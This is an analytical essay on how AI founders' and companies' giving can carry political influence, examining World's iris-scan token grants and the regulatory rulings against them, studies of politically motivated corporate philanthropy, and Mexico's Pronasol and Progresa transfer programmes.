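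One of the founders' first gifts shows how hard such influence is to judge. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. If the money follows the programme's published rules, the founder cannot favour one family over another. But the programme carries the president's name, and his administration helps decide how to regulate AI. The founder may simply think that children should have savings, but rules about who receives the money cannot show why a donor chose that programme over another.

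### What defenders say, and gifts of this size

Reich also gives two of the best arguments for the donors' side. Private money lets people support things a majority would not vote for, so the government does not have a monopoly on deciding what counts as a public good. Donors can also run experiments that are too slow or risky for politicians who face an election in two years. If an experiment works, the government can take it over.

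The argument from variety favours many donors over a few, so it supports the employee programme better than the founders' pledges. It would support both better if the donors did not all work for the same company. Seven founders control $112 billion, so applicants for that money have only seven donors to approach, though that is still better than one. A critic of the Windfall Clause feared that a winning firm's chief executive would pick the causes. At Anthropic, the chief executive controls about a seventh of the founders' money.

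The argument from experiment justifies smaller sums than these. A trial of cash payments to laid-off workers in three cities might cost $100 million, less than 1% of one founder's pledge. If the trial works, the case for leaving the rest of the money to the donor's judgment is weaker, because the remaining decision is whom to help on a large scale, and governments exist to make that kind of decision. The donor could answer that the government may decline to take over a programme that works.

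That answer is strongest for people who cannot vote in American elections. American voters are not accountable to people in Malawi, and Amodei defends philanthropy partly by pointing to the lives the Gates Foundation has saved in poor countries. His other example, the American HIV programme PEPFAR, is government-funded, so voters do not always neglect foreigners. But the dissolution of USAID showed how quickly a government can withdraw such help, and private donations do not depend on who wins the next election. It seems wrong to tell a founder to leave malaria to Congress. The people who receive bed nets can also refuse them, and researchers can count how many children survive.

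Future people have even less of a voice, so some defenders think donors should spend heavily on preventing disasters that could kill or impoverish them. But future people cannot correct a donor's mistakes. A founder might sincerely believe that future generations need Anthropic to stay ahead of its rivals, and fund research and advocacy on that basis. If the plan worked, the founder's remaining shares would rise in value.

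## World's tokens in exchange for an iris scan

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a cryptocurrency project that Sam Altman co-founded a few years before ChatGPT came out. It gives people digital tokens if they let a machine scan their irises. Fortune (2023) described its two aims as distinguishing people from bots online and providing a basic income in case AI upended the economy.

World is a token project, not a windfall pledge. No AI company appears to have promised it any profits, and its tokens carry no claim on OpenAI's profits. Recipients who want money have to find a buyer for their tokens. But World has already given something of value directly to millions of people, which most pledges have yet to do, and a private body decided what those people received and what they had to do to get it.

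### How a person gets the tokens

The user downloads an app and then visits an Orb, a metal sphere that photographs the face and irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a code and compares it with the codes from earlier scans. If none matches, the user gets a World ID, which shows that its holder is a real person who has not enrolled before.

According to the project's description on DEX Screener, independent local businesses run the Orbs, and anyone with a verified World ID can claim recurring grants of the token, WLD, subject to some restrictions on availability. Users can sell the tokens straight away or keep them and hope the price rises. Value the Markets' *World Foundation Closes $65 Million in WLD Token Sales Through OTC Transactions* reports nearly 18 million verified people.

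### Who sets the terms

World Assets, a company in the British Virgin Islands, decides how many tokens users get and when, and it can change the amounts. Its only director is the World Foundation, a nonprofit that oversees the project. Tools for Humanity, a separate for-profit company chaired by Altman, builds the technology. Token holders are supposed to get a vote on some matters eventually, and the foundation's board would have to try to carry out their recommendations unless these conflicted with the directors' legal duties.

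World capped the supply at 10 billion tokens for the first 15 years. When the token launched in July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that 75% would go to the "community", 13.5% to investors and 9.8% to the initial development team, with 1.7% in reserve. An earlier plan had given the community 80%.

The community's 7.5 billion tokens would provide little as a global basic income. Early users in Kenya got 25 tokens each. At that rate, the supply would cover 300 million people, less than 4% of the world's population. If the tokens were divided equally among everyone alive, each person would get a single payment of slightly less than one token.

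The founders and managers also decided where to offer tokens first. Fortune reported that users in the United States got no tokens at first because the legal status of cryptocurrency there was uncertain. Weiss (2025) reported that Americans could claim them from the end of April 2025, almost two years after Kenyans could.

World has little room to favor individuals, because anyone whose irises pass the check gets the standard grant, including people who dislike Altman. It can choose which countries it pays in, and the size and timing of grants. For example, it could stop paying in a country whose parliament was drafting a strict privacy bill, but it could not easily pay the bill's supporters less than its opponents.

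### What one grant was worth

The Kenyan grant of 25 tokens was worth about $50 in mid-2023, or $2 a token. The price peaked at $11.70 in March 2024, according to Value the Markets. Blockworks' *World's biometric identity ambitions draw $135M in fresh funding* reports that by May 2025 the price had fallen 88% from its 2024 high, which implies about $1.40 a token.

| Date of sale | Price per token | Value of 25 tokens |
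|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | $2.00 | $50 |
| March 2024 | $11.70 | $293 |
| May 2025 | $1.40 | $35 |

Someone who held the tokens from 2023 to 2025 saw them rise almost sixfold along the way but ended up losing about a third of their value. A person relying on the money for rent could not plan around such swings. Blockworks' *World's killer consumer app might be UBI* takes the idea of World as a basic income seriously but concludes that it depends on the token's price.

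World's own decisions affect the price too. Ryan reported in *How Sam Altman's Worldcoin Engineered Its Token Launch* that World sent 43 million tokens to users at launch and lent 100 million to trading firms. Together these were only 1.4% of the eventual supply. Releasing the rest faster would help new recipients but would probably lower the value of earlier recipients' tokens. Like OpenAI's product credits, the tokens cost the giver much less than their stated value, because World creates them.

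### Recruitment in poorer countries

World did much of its early testing in developing countries. For an April 2022 investigation in *MIT Technology Review*, Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi interviewed more than 35 people in six countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Sudan. They concluded that the company's representatives had used deceptive marketing, gathered more personal data than the company acknowledged and failed to get meaningful informed consent. Some recruiters offered cash or a chance to win AirPods. Orb operators earned a commission on sign-ups, so they had little reason to spend time explaining what the scan was for. Alex Blania, who runs Tools for Humanity, replied that it was still a small start-up and didn't have hundreds of experienced staff, as Uber does.

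The official launch in 2023 drew much larger crowds. *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that more than 350,000 Kenyans signed up within a week, about a quarter of World's users at the time. The tokens were worth about 7,000 Kenyan shillings, a considerable sum for many who queued.

### Brazil's ban on paying for scans

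Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, began investigating World in November 2024. In January 2025 it ordered World to stop paying Brazilians for iris scans, in tokens or in any other form. World could still scan people who wanted a World ID, as long as it didn't pay them.

Brazilian law requires consent to be free and informed. Miriam Wimmer, an ANPD director, thought payment was often the main or only reason people agreed to a scan, and that the poorer they were, the less free their choice was. Many apparently did not know they were creating a global digital identity. Sabbat (2025), in *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, quotes this reasoning and adds that World had concentrated its scanning sites in outlying districts where many people had low incomes. ANPD staff also stressed that people could not undo the scan. World maintained that it complied with Brazilian law, according to A Gazeta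 do Amapá.

World twice proposed to resume, and the ANPD's board refused both times. In March 2025 it offered to move the token claim into a separate part of the app, release the tokens gradually to people who used the service, and stop staff at the scanning sites from discussing the payment. It also wanted to use fraud prevention instead of consent as its legal ground for processing the data. Miola (2025) pointed out in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD* that users would still get paid and that World itself had called consent the ground that protected them best. The board set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day World broke the order.

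In May, World proposed paying people nothing for their own scans. After 24 hours, they could invite friends and earn tokens for each friend who was scanned. The ANPD's technical staff thought this complied with the order because it broke the direct link between a scan and a payment. The board disagreed, and Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* dates the board's refusal to 6 August 2025. Sabbat argued that World would still be spending money to collect iris scans, and that the plan changed the form of the payment but not its effect on consent.

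The staff had a point, since a newcomer with no one to recruit would earn nothing. But anyone who expected to recruit five cousins would still see the scan as a way to make money, and the cousins would hear about it from a relative who would earn money if they agreed.

The ban is a precaution, not a final ruling on whether World broke the law. In July 2026 São Paulo's public prosecutors sued Tools for Humanity and Amazon's Brazilian cloud business for 240 million reais. They allege that World scanned more than 400,000 people in the city for rewards of 300 to 700 reais each (Gonçalves, 2026, *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas*). The claim comes to up to 600 reais per person, about as much as the alleged rewards. Prosecutors also said that the scanning had focused on the city's outskirts (InfoMoney, 2026, *MP pede R$ 240 milhões por coleta de íris atrelada a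 pagamento*). They asked the court for an early order preserving the data (Albuquerque, 2026, *Ministério Público processa empresas por escaneamento de íris*). Tools for Humanity denies wrongdoing.

### The Kenyan judgment

In Kenya, five civil society groups, led by the Katiba Institute, took World to the High Court in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (Kenya Law, 2025). World's companies replied that people took part voluntarily and with informed consent, and that they had not paid anyone ordinary currency for personal data. They had earlier told the data commissioner that they collected as little data as possible and that Orb operators had no access to it.

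Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled against them on 5 May 2025. She found that they had started collecting data before registering with the commissioner and had not properly assessed the privacy risks. In September 2022 their lawyers had told the commissioner that they would go ahead despite an instruction to restrict their data processing. She barred them from using consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency and gave them seven days to destroy the Kenyan data under the commissioner's supervision. The Katiba Institute has since welcomed the deletion.

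Aburili wrote that tokens might pressure vulnerable people into agreeing, and rather quickly concluded that consent had not been free. Her finding that Orb operators had sometimes accepted the terms on users' behalf is a firmer basis for the ruling, because it would make consent invalid even if nobody had received a token. She also found no evidence that World had explained the long-term risks.

In the autumn of 2025, the National Privacy Commission of the Philippines took a similar view of payment when it ordered Tools for Humanity to stop processing data in the country.

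One objection to these decisions is that they can leave poor people worse off. A Brazilian who understands the risks and would accept a scan for 400 reais may now have the scan but not the money. People also take unpleasant jobs because they need the wages, and courts don't usually treat their consent as invalid. But a cleaner knows what the job involves and can quit, whereas someone who sells an iris scan may not know what it will be used for and can't change their irises. The objection would be much stronger if World could show that most recruits understood what they were agreeing to.

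### World's privacy design

World's main response to privacy concerns is that the Orb deletes its images unless the user agrees to let World store them. In Kenya, it also cited zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people show they hold a valid World ID without revealing which one. If the system works as described, a shop or website can check that a customer is human without learning the customer's name.

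Even when World deletes the images, it has to keep some information derived from a person's first scan so that it can compare later scans with it and catch anyone who comes back for a second grant. Whether anyone could trace that information back to an individual depends on how well World makes it anonymous, which the ANPD was still examining in August 2025.

Good privacy engineering lowers the risk that people accept when they agree to a scan, but it would not settle the argument about consent, because a person who can't judge the risk may still accept it only for the money.

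### Conditions that identify recipients and conditions that serve the giver

World has a good reason to check that each person is unique. Any scheme that pays everyone once must stop someone with three phones from claiming three times. Official documents can't fully solve this, because hundreds of millions of people have none and a dual national could claim on two passports. An iris scan works across borders and doesn't depend on a government that might leave out a minority it dislikes. A global dividend like the one Yelizarova proposes would have to deal with these same problems.

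But some conditions mainly help the payer. One test is whether the payer would drop the condition if it had another reliable way to pay each person exactly once. The last two conditions in this table come from World's rejected proposals in Brazil.

| Condition | Needed to pay each person once? | What World gains |
|---|---|---|
| Show that you have not claimed before | Yes | It avoids paying twice |
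| Show it with an iris scan | Only if other identification won't do | Another verified World ID |
| Take tokens instead of cash | No | A wider market for its token |
| Use the app before the tokens arrive | No | A more active user |
| Bring a friend for a scan | No | Another verified World ID |

(Conditions such as sending children to school belong in neither group, because they are meant to help the recipient's family.)

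The iris scan is the hardest to classify because it both identifies the recipient and builds World's business. The business side has become more prominent. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) reported in July that the foundation had raised $52.5 million to bring World ID to organisations, consumers and AI agents. In October World began offering large companies a way to check that people on Zoom calls are not deepfakes, and it will put Orbs in clients' offices so that staff can sign up. Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next* (2026) reports that some of the first financial firms in line to use the service, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought WLD.

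These customers want a large pool of verified people, so each person who accepted tokens for a scan helped build something World can sell. That makes the grants look more like payment for a service than a gift. A recipient who thinks of the tokens as a share of AI's gains may not ask whether $50 is a fair price.

World's identity app is available in more than 150 countries, but users still need an Orb to prove that they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). A payer with no identity business could let people choose between an iris scan and a passport or tax number. Most people could then collect their money without having their eyes scanned, and if 1% of recipients managed to claim twice, the scheme would cost about 1% more.

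## Giving by large US companies and the politicians it reaches

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that politics drives about 6.3% of charitable giving by large American companies. A single grant rarely reveals why a company made it, so the economists looked across thousands of grants for shifts towards places where a politician had just become useful to the donor. They later found that charities tend to write to regulators alongside the companies that fund them. Most of these companies had nothing to do with AI, but they could choose recipients as freely as AI developers now can.

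### Grants that follow committee seats

Bertrand and colleagues studied 324 foundations tied to companies in the Fortune 500 or the S&P 500, using grants listed in tax returns covering 1998 to 2014. The average foundation gave nearly $6 million a year to about 125 recipients.

The economists also needed to know how much each member of the House of Representatives mattered to each company. American companies must disclose the issues they lobby on, and each congressional committee handles certain issues. Suppose a bank lobbies mainly on financial regulation, and the representative for a district in Ohio joins the Financial Services Committee. That representative now matters more to the bank, so the economists checked whether the bank's foundation gave more to charities in the district. Politicians like to take credit for new youth centres, so a grant for one can please them without adding to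 their campaign funds.

Bertrand and colleagues compared each foundation's giving in a district with its own giving there at other times, because comparing different districts would be misleading. Banks, for example, employ many people in New York and give to charities there, and New York's representatives often want seats on the Financial Services Committee. The researchers also adjusted for changes in a foundation's total giving and for anything that made a district more attractive to all donors at once.

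They ran the same test on the companies' political action committees (PACs), which collect money from employees and shareholders and give it to candidates. When the number of relevant issues a representative handled rose by 1%, PAC contributions rose by about 0.64% and charitable grants in the district by about 0.04%. A foundation gave about 4% more in a district whose representative handled any of the company's main issues. The response was at least 30% larger for committee chairs and the most senior members of the minority party. It was strongest for grants to education, and too weak to distinguish from zero for health, the arts and the environment.

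### Departures and board seats

The second design used departures from Congress. A departing representative has little left to offer a company, and the successor usually starts with less valuable committee seats. In a representative's last term, grants to local charities were about 5% lower than usual and PAC contributions about 27% lower. Both recovered as the successor gained seniority. There is no obvious reason for a district's need for charity to dip in just those years.

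The third design used politicians' ties to nonprofits instead of geography. Members of Congress must disclose positions they hold at nonprofits, usually board seats, and Bertrand and colleagues found 1,087 nonprofits with such ties. Each connected nonprofit had received money from an average of about five of the corporate foundations, compared with fewer than 0.1 for other nonprofits. Controlling for size, location and field barely narrowed the gap. But politicians may prefer to join the boards of famous charities, which attract donors anyway.

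A stricter version of the analysis followed the same company and charity over time. When the politician's committees came to cover one more issue the company lobbied on, the chance of a grant that year rose by about 3.5%, which is small in absolute terms because the chance was only 0.4% to begin with.

### How 6.3% comes out of the data

The estimate rests on a comparison between charity and PAC money. Bertrand and colleagues assumed that all PAC money is political and that political charity responds to committee seats just as strongly. If every charitable dollar were political, grants would then rise by 0.637% for each 1% rise in relevant issues. They actually rose by 0.040%, as if a small part of the giving responded fully and the rest did not respond at all:

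political share = 0.040 / 0.637 ≈ 6.3%

American companies gave about $18 billion to charity in 2014, and 6.3% of that is $1.13 billion. This was about 2.5 times annual PAC contributions, which Bertrand and colleagues put at $464 million, and 35% of spending on federal lobbying. The $464 million covers all PACs, but the ratio is nearly the same for the sampled companies alone. In an average district over a two-year Congress, each company gave $21,360 to charities and $509 through its PAC. 6.3% of $21,360 is about $1,350, or 2.6 times the PAC money.

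The 6.3% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 10.4%. A version with fewer controls gives 15.9%. If a committee seat raises the value of PAC money twice as much as the value of charity, the estimate doubles to 12.6%. More than nine in ten combinations of foundation and district had no grants, so the estimate probably reflects more where foundations chose to give than how much they gave. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledged that their model could not fully account for these zeros.

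The evidence for the dollar total is weaker still. Bertrand and colleagues estimated the rate from foundation grants, which came to about $5.5 billion in 2014, and applied it to all corporate giving. If the rate held only for foundations, the political part would be about $350 million, which is less than PACs gave. The economists suspected that companies' direct gifts were, if anything, more political than foundation grants. That is plausible, but nobody can check it because companies don't have to disclose who receives those gifts.

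### Charities that comment alongside their donors

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) turned from Congress to federal agencies in *Hall of Mirrors*. When an agency plans a new regulation, it publishes a draft, usually invites comments for 30 to 60 days, and must consider them. Officials expect a bank to oppose a costly rule for banks. They may take the same objection more seriously from a housing charity, especially if they don't know that the bank funds it.

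The economists, now joined by Brad Hackinen, matched foundation grants to comments that 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits submitted between 2003 and 2016. They counted a gift as recent if the company made it in the year of the comment or the year before.

| What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| Whether a company and a charity comment on the same rule in a given year | 76% more likely after a recent gift, from a base of 0.175% |
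| How similar their comments are | Closer by 6% of a standard deviation after a recent gift |
| How closely the agency's discussion of the final rule matches the company's comment | Closer by 16% of a standard deviation if a charity it recently funded also commented |
| How often the agency names the company | 33% more often if a charity it recently funded also commented |

The first two results come from comparing the same company and charity over time, so a lasting relationship between them cannot explain the change. The last two come from comparing companies that commented on the same rule.

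In the strictest test, gifts made the year after a comment did not predict joint commenting, which counts against the idea that the company and the charity simply became interested in the same subjects around then. Joint commenting was also fairly common for companies, with about a tenth of the average company's comments accompanied by one from a charity it had recently funded.

The evidence on language is weaker. Bertrand and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the words in each pair of comments, giving unusual words extra weight. The difference they found, 6% of a standard deviation, is so small that someone reading two letters side by side would probably miss it, and the estimate is only marginally significant. Because similar words can express opposite opinions, they also scored how negative each comment was. They found no sign that charities took the opposite tone from their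 recent donors, but the tones didn't move closer together either.

Regulators' responses are harder to interpret. Agencies publish a discussion of the comments with each final rule, and the economists used this text because the binding rule is too terse to compare with a letter. An agency can discuss an objection at length and then reject it, so a close match shows that the company got the agency's attention, not that it got its way. The result on naming companies comes only from agencies that regularly name commenters. Across all agencies the effect was much smaller, and some estimates were not statistically significant. Controlling for each company's spending on lobbying the agency barely changed the results, which makes it less likely that lobbyists were responsible.

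### Buying opinions or helping allies

These findings could mean that charities change what they tell regulators in return for money, or that companies find charities that already agree with them and pay for the staff time it takes to write a comment.

One of the paper's examples fits either reading. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which helps poorer families get affordable housing and credit. The next year, the bank and the institute both complained that a proposed mortgage rule would make it too hard for people to borrow. Greenlining had good reasons of its own to worry about large down payments, and Bertrand and colleagues did not accuse anyone of deception.

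Other cases look much worse. Florida Power and Light had given $225,000 to the Florida branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. In 2014 the branch filed comments with state regulators that copied the utility's lobbying material word for word. Its director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities. In St. Louis, another NAACP branch criticised coal to the Environmental Protection Agency and then asked Peabody Coal, a regular donor, about a missing grant. According to the NAACP's national office, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". The director of a charity for laid-off workers might fear the same response from an AI firm. But these cases became public because they were scandalous, so they can't show how often donors behave this way.

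Corporate donations can mislead regulators even if they go only to charities that already agree with the company and say so honestly. Suppose ten charities care about a rule and five agree with the company. If the company pays those five to comment and the others can't afford to, the agency hears only from the five that support the company.

### What the tests rule out

The designs account well for anything constant, such as a company's attachment to its home town, but less well for changes that happen to coincide. For example, a company might open a warehouse in a district just as the representative joins an important committee, and give to local charities because its new employees live there.

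Bertrand and colleagues tested this in the 2020 paper using redistricting. States redraw their congressional districts after each census, so a charity can get a new representative without moving. Donations to these charities still followed the committee seats of whoever represented them, which a new warehouse would not explain. But when they analysed individual charities in the full sample, the link between location and giving disappeared under the strictest controls. They argued that companies often switch between charities within a district, which would hide the effect in this analysis, and simulations supported their explanation.

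This evidence does not show who initiated the donations. A representative with a new committee seat might ask companies to support the local food bank, or the food bank's fundraiser might mention the representative in an application. A company that agrees would still be giving because of the politician's position, but it would be responding to pressure as well as seeking influence. The 2020 paper also did not measure whether companies got anything in return.

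Later research supports the general idea that company money follows committee seats. Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, describe work by Teso, who found that executives' personal campaign contributions to a member of Congress rose by 11% when the member joined a committee that mattered to the executive's company. Teso's result concerns campaign money, so it does not confirm the 6.3% for charity. Bombardini and Trebbi count politically motivated charity as part of a company's total political effort, which they put at about $7 million for the average S&P 500 company in 2015–16. They also co-wrote both original studies, so their review is not an independent check.

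### The other 93.7%

Some of the remaining corporate giving may also be self-interested, because the method detects only donations that change with committee assignments in Congress. It would miss a company's yearly support for the same hospital to stay friendly with a long-serving committee chair, as well as gifts meant to please a governor or mayor.

Gifts to charities that comment on regulations may also fall outside the 6.3%. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand and colleagues found that the average company gave about 8% of its donations to charities that at some point commented on the same rules it did. Many of those gifts must have had nothing to do with the comments, and some may already be part of the 6.3%, so the two figures can't be added.

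Companies also give to repair their reputations. Werbel and Wortman, in *Strategic Philanthropy*, studied 163 corporate foundations and found that companies gave more after negative media coverage, both in total and to education. Other gifts may help recruit staff or go to the chief executive's favourite causes.

A grant made for political reasons can still do good, since a reading programme helps the children it teaches whatever the donor wanted from their representative. But children in other districts may lose out, because a better programme there may go without money if their representative isn't on a committee that matters to the donor.

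### What the rate would mean for $1 billion of AI money

Suppose an AI developer gives away $1 billion and behaves like the companies in the 2020 study.

| Estimate | Political share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the confidence interval | 2.7% | $27 million |
| Main estimate | 6.3% | $63 million |
| Top of the confidence interval | 10.4% | $104 million |
| Version with fewer controls | 15.9% | $159 million |

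If the developer divided $63 million among the districts of a committee with 50 members, charities in each district would get about $1.3 million, while a PAC can give a candidate only $5,000 per race. Anthropic's ban on political giving from its Public Benefit Fund would probably not cover a grant to a youth centre in a committee member's district, because such a grant is legally ordinary charity.

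There is good reason to doubt that 6.3% applies to AI developers, though. The average foundation in the study gave about $6 million a year, so its political part would be roughly $370,000. A company that gives $1 billion a year doesn't necessarily need 170 times as much political charity, since a representative can attend only so many openings of charity projects. If the political part stayed at $370,000, it would be 0.04% of the company's giving.

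But AI developers may have more to gain from politicians than most companies do. A single law could delay their products or make them pay for accidents. Bertrand and colleagues found that joint commenting was more common in industries dominated by a few firms and on rules that attracted many comments, and both conditions fit AI. They also found weak evidence that research and policy organisations were harder to sway than other charities, which is mildly reassuring about grants to think tanks.

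PAC contributions have also become a poorer measure of a company's political priorities. Since 2010, companies have been able to fund super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give to candidates directly. Bombardini and Trebbi show that super PACs now handle far more money than ordinary PACs. A company that relied on super PACs might have a small PAC that revealed little. Much AI money will also pass through donor-advised funds, and this kind of test would miss it.

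### Running the same tests on AI developers

Researchers could already start with the OpenAI Foundation, whose tax returns list its grants and recipients. OpenAI's lobbying reports list the issues it lobbies on, which can help identify the committees that matter to it. Committee seats change with each new Congress, including the one that opens in January 2027. Researchers could then check whether grants to a district rise after its representative joins one of those committees, compared with earlier grants to that district and with grants to other districts over the same period.

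This test would miss subtle favouritism if it covered only one donor. The 2020 study had more than 600,000 combinations of foundation, district and Congress. Suppose 3,000 charities apply to OpenAI and 7% succeed, about the same rate as in the first round of the People-First AI Fund. If 600 of the applicants are in the districts of new committee members, an even-handed process would fund about 42 of them. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if about 53 or more won, a quarter more than expected. The 4% difference in the 2020 study would add only one or two winners. The Foundation would also have to share its list of rejected applicants, to show whether a district got more grants only because more of its charities applied.

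Researchers could use reviewers' scores to test, better than *Hall of Mirrors* does, whether a donor changes charities' opinions or picks charities that already agree with it. Charities that just missed a grant should closely resemble those that just got one, as long as the Foundation followed the scores. Researchers could compare what the two groups later told regulators and legislators about AI. If the winners criticised OpenAI less often, or used more of its language, the money would be the likely cause, because both groups would have started with similar views.

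Internal documents could show motives more directly. In 1993 the Mobil Foundation, the oil company's charitable arm, drew up a list of proposed grants for the following year. Most entries in the list, which was later leaked, had a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil". The entry for one scientific academy mentioned its potential to challenge environmental regulators behind the scenes. An attorney general investigating an AI developer's charity could ask for its grant recommendations and check whether they describe similar benefits to the developer.

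## Payments fixed by formula in Mexico and Alaska

A company can steer a grant towards a legislator's district because no rule determines where the grant must go. Mexico's government once had similar freedom with its main poverty programme. In 1997 it launched a new programme that paid households according to a published formula, and political scientists have studied how both programmes affected elections. Alaska has paid its residents equal shares of its oil wealth since 1982. A formula set the amount for decades, but more recently the state's politicians have had to agree on it.

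### Pronasol, where officials chose the projects

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed Mexico since 1929, but in 1988 it nearly lost the presidency to a left-wing coalition led by Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, and many Mexicans believed it won only by fraud. The new president, Carlos Salinas, soon launched the National Solidarity Programme, known as Pronasol. Residents of a village or neighbourhood formed a committee to request a project such as a paved road or a clinic, and officials decided which requests to fund. According to Carleton College's *Characteristics of the National Solidarity Program (PRONASOL)*, Salinas controlled the programme directly, and it worked through about 70,000 local committees.

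In the congressional elections of 1991, the PRI's share of the vote was 11 points higher than in 1988. Critics suspected that Pronasol's spending had won back the votes, while the government insisted that the programme had nothing to do with party politics. Molinar Horcasitas and Weldon (1994), in *Programa Nacional de Solidaridad*, tested the government's claim by comparing what Pronasol spent per person in each of 31 states in 1990 with the state's poverty, economic output, indigenous population and votes in 1988. If officials had ignored politics, the votes should have made no difference to spending.

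Votes did affect how much each state received. Pronasol was an anti-poverty programme, but poorer states received less per person than richer ones, after adjusting for output and indigenous population. States that had voted heavily for the PRI received more. Votes mattered more in states that were due to elect governors or other state officials in 1991. Pronasol spent more in those states if Cárdenas's coalition had done well in 1988, and less if the conservative National Action Party (PAN) had done well. Poverty, output and indigenous population together explained 28% of the variation in spending between states. Adding the PAN's vote and the timing of state elections raised that to 52%.

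This looks like an attempt by the PRI to win back voters who had deserted it. Cárdenas's supporters resembled the PRI's own, and a new clinic might bring them back, whereas the PAN's voters had different needs and were harder to convert. Molinar Horcasitas and Weldon suspected that even in Cárdenas's strongholds the money went mainly to groups loyal to the PRI, but they had only state-level figures and couldn't tell who received it.

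Thirty-one states is a small sample for an analysis with six explanatory variables, and state averages can hide differences within a state. There is also a less sinister explanation for why poor states got less, which Molinar Horcasitas and Weldon thought the most likely. Pronasol paid for projects that people organised themselves to request, and the very poor often lack the time, schooling and contacts to organise. A programme that gives grants only to people who submit good applications could have the same bias even if nobody running it cares about politics.

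They also did not think the politics were disgraceful. They argued that politicians in every democracy consider votes when they spend money, and that it was encouraging that a protest vote had made Mexico's government take notice. Even if this defence holds for Mexico, it is little help to an AI firm that chooses its own recipients, because the public cannot vote against the firm.

Alberto Díaz-Cayeros, Federico Estévez and Beatriz Magaloni later studied Pronasol using municipal data. *Clientelism and portfolio diversification* (Magaloni, Díaz-Cayeros and Estévez 2009) compares the PRI to an investor who spreads money across different assets. Private benefits, such as a loan to one farmer, help keep supporters loyal because the party can withdraw them from anyone who defects. A road or a water supply also serves opponents nearby, so it is a riskier way to buy votes but can reach more voters.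 The PRI relied more on private benefits where its support was secure and more on public works where it faced competition. Their book, *The Political Logic of Poverty Relief*, examines how many votes each kind of spending wins and how discretionary benefits compare with entitlements, which a government owes to everyone who qualifies.

### How Progresa chose villages and households

A currency crisis in 1995 pushed more than 16 million Mexicans into poverty, and the existing programmes did little for most of them. Three-quarters of the anti-poverty budget was spent in urban areas, where most of it went to households that weren't poor, according to De La O's *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* (2013). In 1997, President Ernesto Zedillo of the PRI launched Progresa to pay poor rural families directly.

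Officials chose the recipients in two stages. They first used census data to score each village for poverty, sorted the villages into five grades and gave priority to the two poorest grades. A village also needed a school and a clinic within reach. Officials then surveyed the households in the selected villages and offered the programme to every household they classed as poor. A village meeting could challenge the list, but people disputed only about 0.1% of the selections.

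The average family received about $35 a month, mostly in cash. That was roughly a quarter of what a poor rural household would otherwise have earned. The money went to the woman who headed the household. Part of it was a scholarship that rose with the child's school grade, because older children give up more in wages by staying in school. To keep the money, families had to send their children to school regularly and go to medical check-ups and talks on health and nutrition. These conditions took up families' time but had an obvious benefit for the children, unlike World's requirement that people take their grants in tokens.

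Progresa's conditions did exclude some people. A village with no school or clinic nearby did not qualify, however poor it was, because families there could not have met the conditions. Progresa therefore missed some of the people the state had already neglected most, much as Pronasol had tended to miss people who couldn't organise a committee. Unlike with Pronasol, though, anybody could read Progresa's criteria and see which villages they left out.

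Zedillo's government also made it hard for politicians to interfere. It published the formula in the federal budget, which the lower house of Congress had to approve. A new agency ran the programme without going through state governors, and its first coordinator was a scientist. From 1998, everything sent to recipients carried a notice that payments didn't depend on supporting any party and that no candidate could grant or withhold them. The government launched the programme a month after the 1997 elections, and later budgets banned any expansion in the six months before an election.

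The PRI had lost its lower-house majority in those elections. A president who needs the opposition's votes to pass a budget has more reason to accept a formula, since the opposition would be unlikely to approve another Pronasol. An AI firm deciding how to give away its own money faces no comparable pressure.

Even with the formula, politicians decided how much money Progresa got each year and how quickly it reached new villages. They could also end it. After the PAN won the presidency in 2000, it kept the programme, which survived under new names until 2019, when President Andrés Manuel López Obrador replaced it with other benefits.

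### Did Progresa win votes?

Progresa's rollout made its effect on elections unusually easy to measure. To evaluate the program, officials randomly chose 320 of 506 eligible villages in seven states to start in September 1998. The other 186 started in January 2000. By the presidential election of July 2000, families in the first group had been eligible for 21 months and those in the second for six. Because the order was random, any consistent difference in how the two groups voted should have come from the extra 15 months of eligibility.

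De La O compared 417 electoral precincts that contained these villages. In precincts with an early village, turnout was 5.3 percentage points higher and the PRI's vote, as a share of all adults, was 3.7 points higher. The opposition parties' votes hardly changed. De La O concluded that the programme had brought the PRI's existing supporters to the polls without winning over other parties' supporters.

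These figures understate the effect of the payments if the data are right, because the average precinct contained six villages and most of them weren't in the experiment. In early precincts, 86% of the households that ended up in the programme had joined early, but so had 52% in late precincts, a gap of 34 points. Scaling up gives the effect of going from no early enrolment to full early enrolment:

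3.7 / 0.34 ≈ 11 points for the PRI

An effect that large would have seriously weakened the hope that formulas could take the politics out of giving. De La O did not think it was vote buying, though. Both groups were receiving money by July 2000, so a party could have threatened either with losing it, and parties sent similar numbers of observers to both sets of precincts. It was more likely that families who had been in the programme longer had seen more of its benefits and gave the government credit.

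Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, reanalysed the experiment and found no effect on support for the governing party. Their result differs from De La O's mostly because of a mistake in locating the villages. Mexico's census and electoral offices keep separate lists of villages, with no shared codes. De La O matched the lists by name, but different villages can share a name, and the offices sometimes use different names for the same village.

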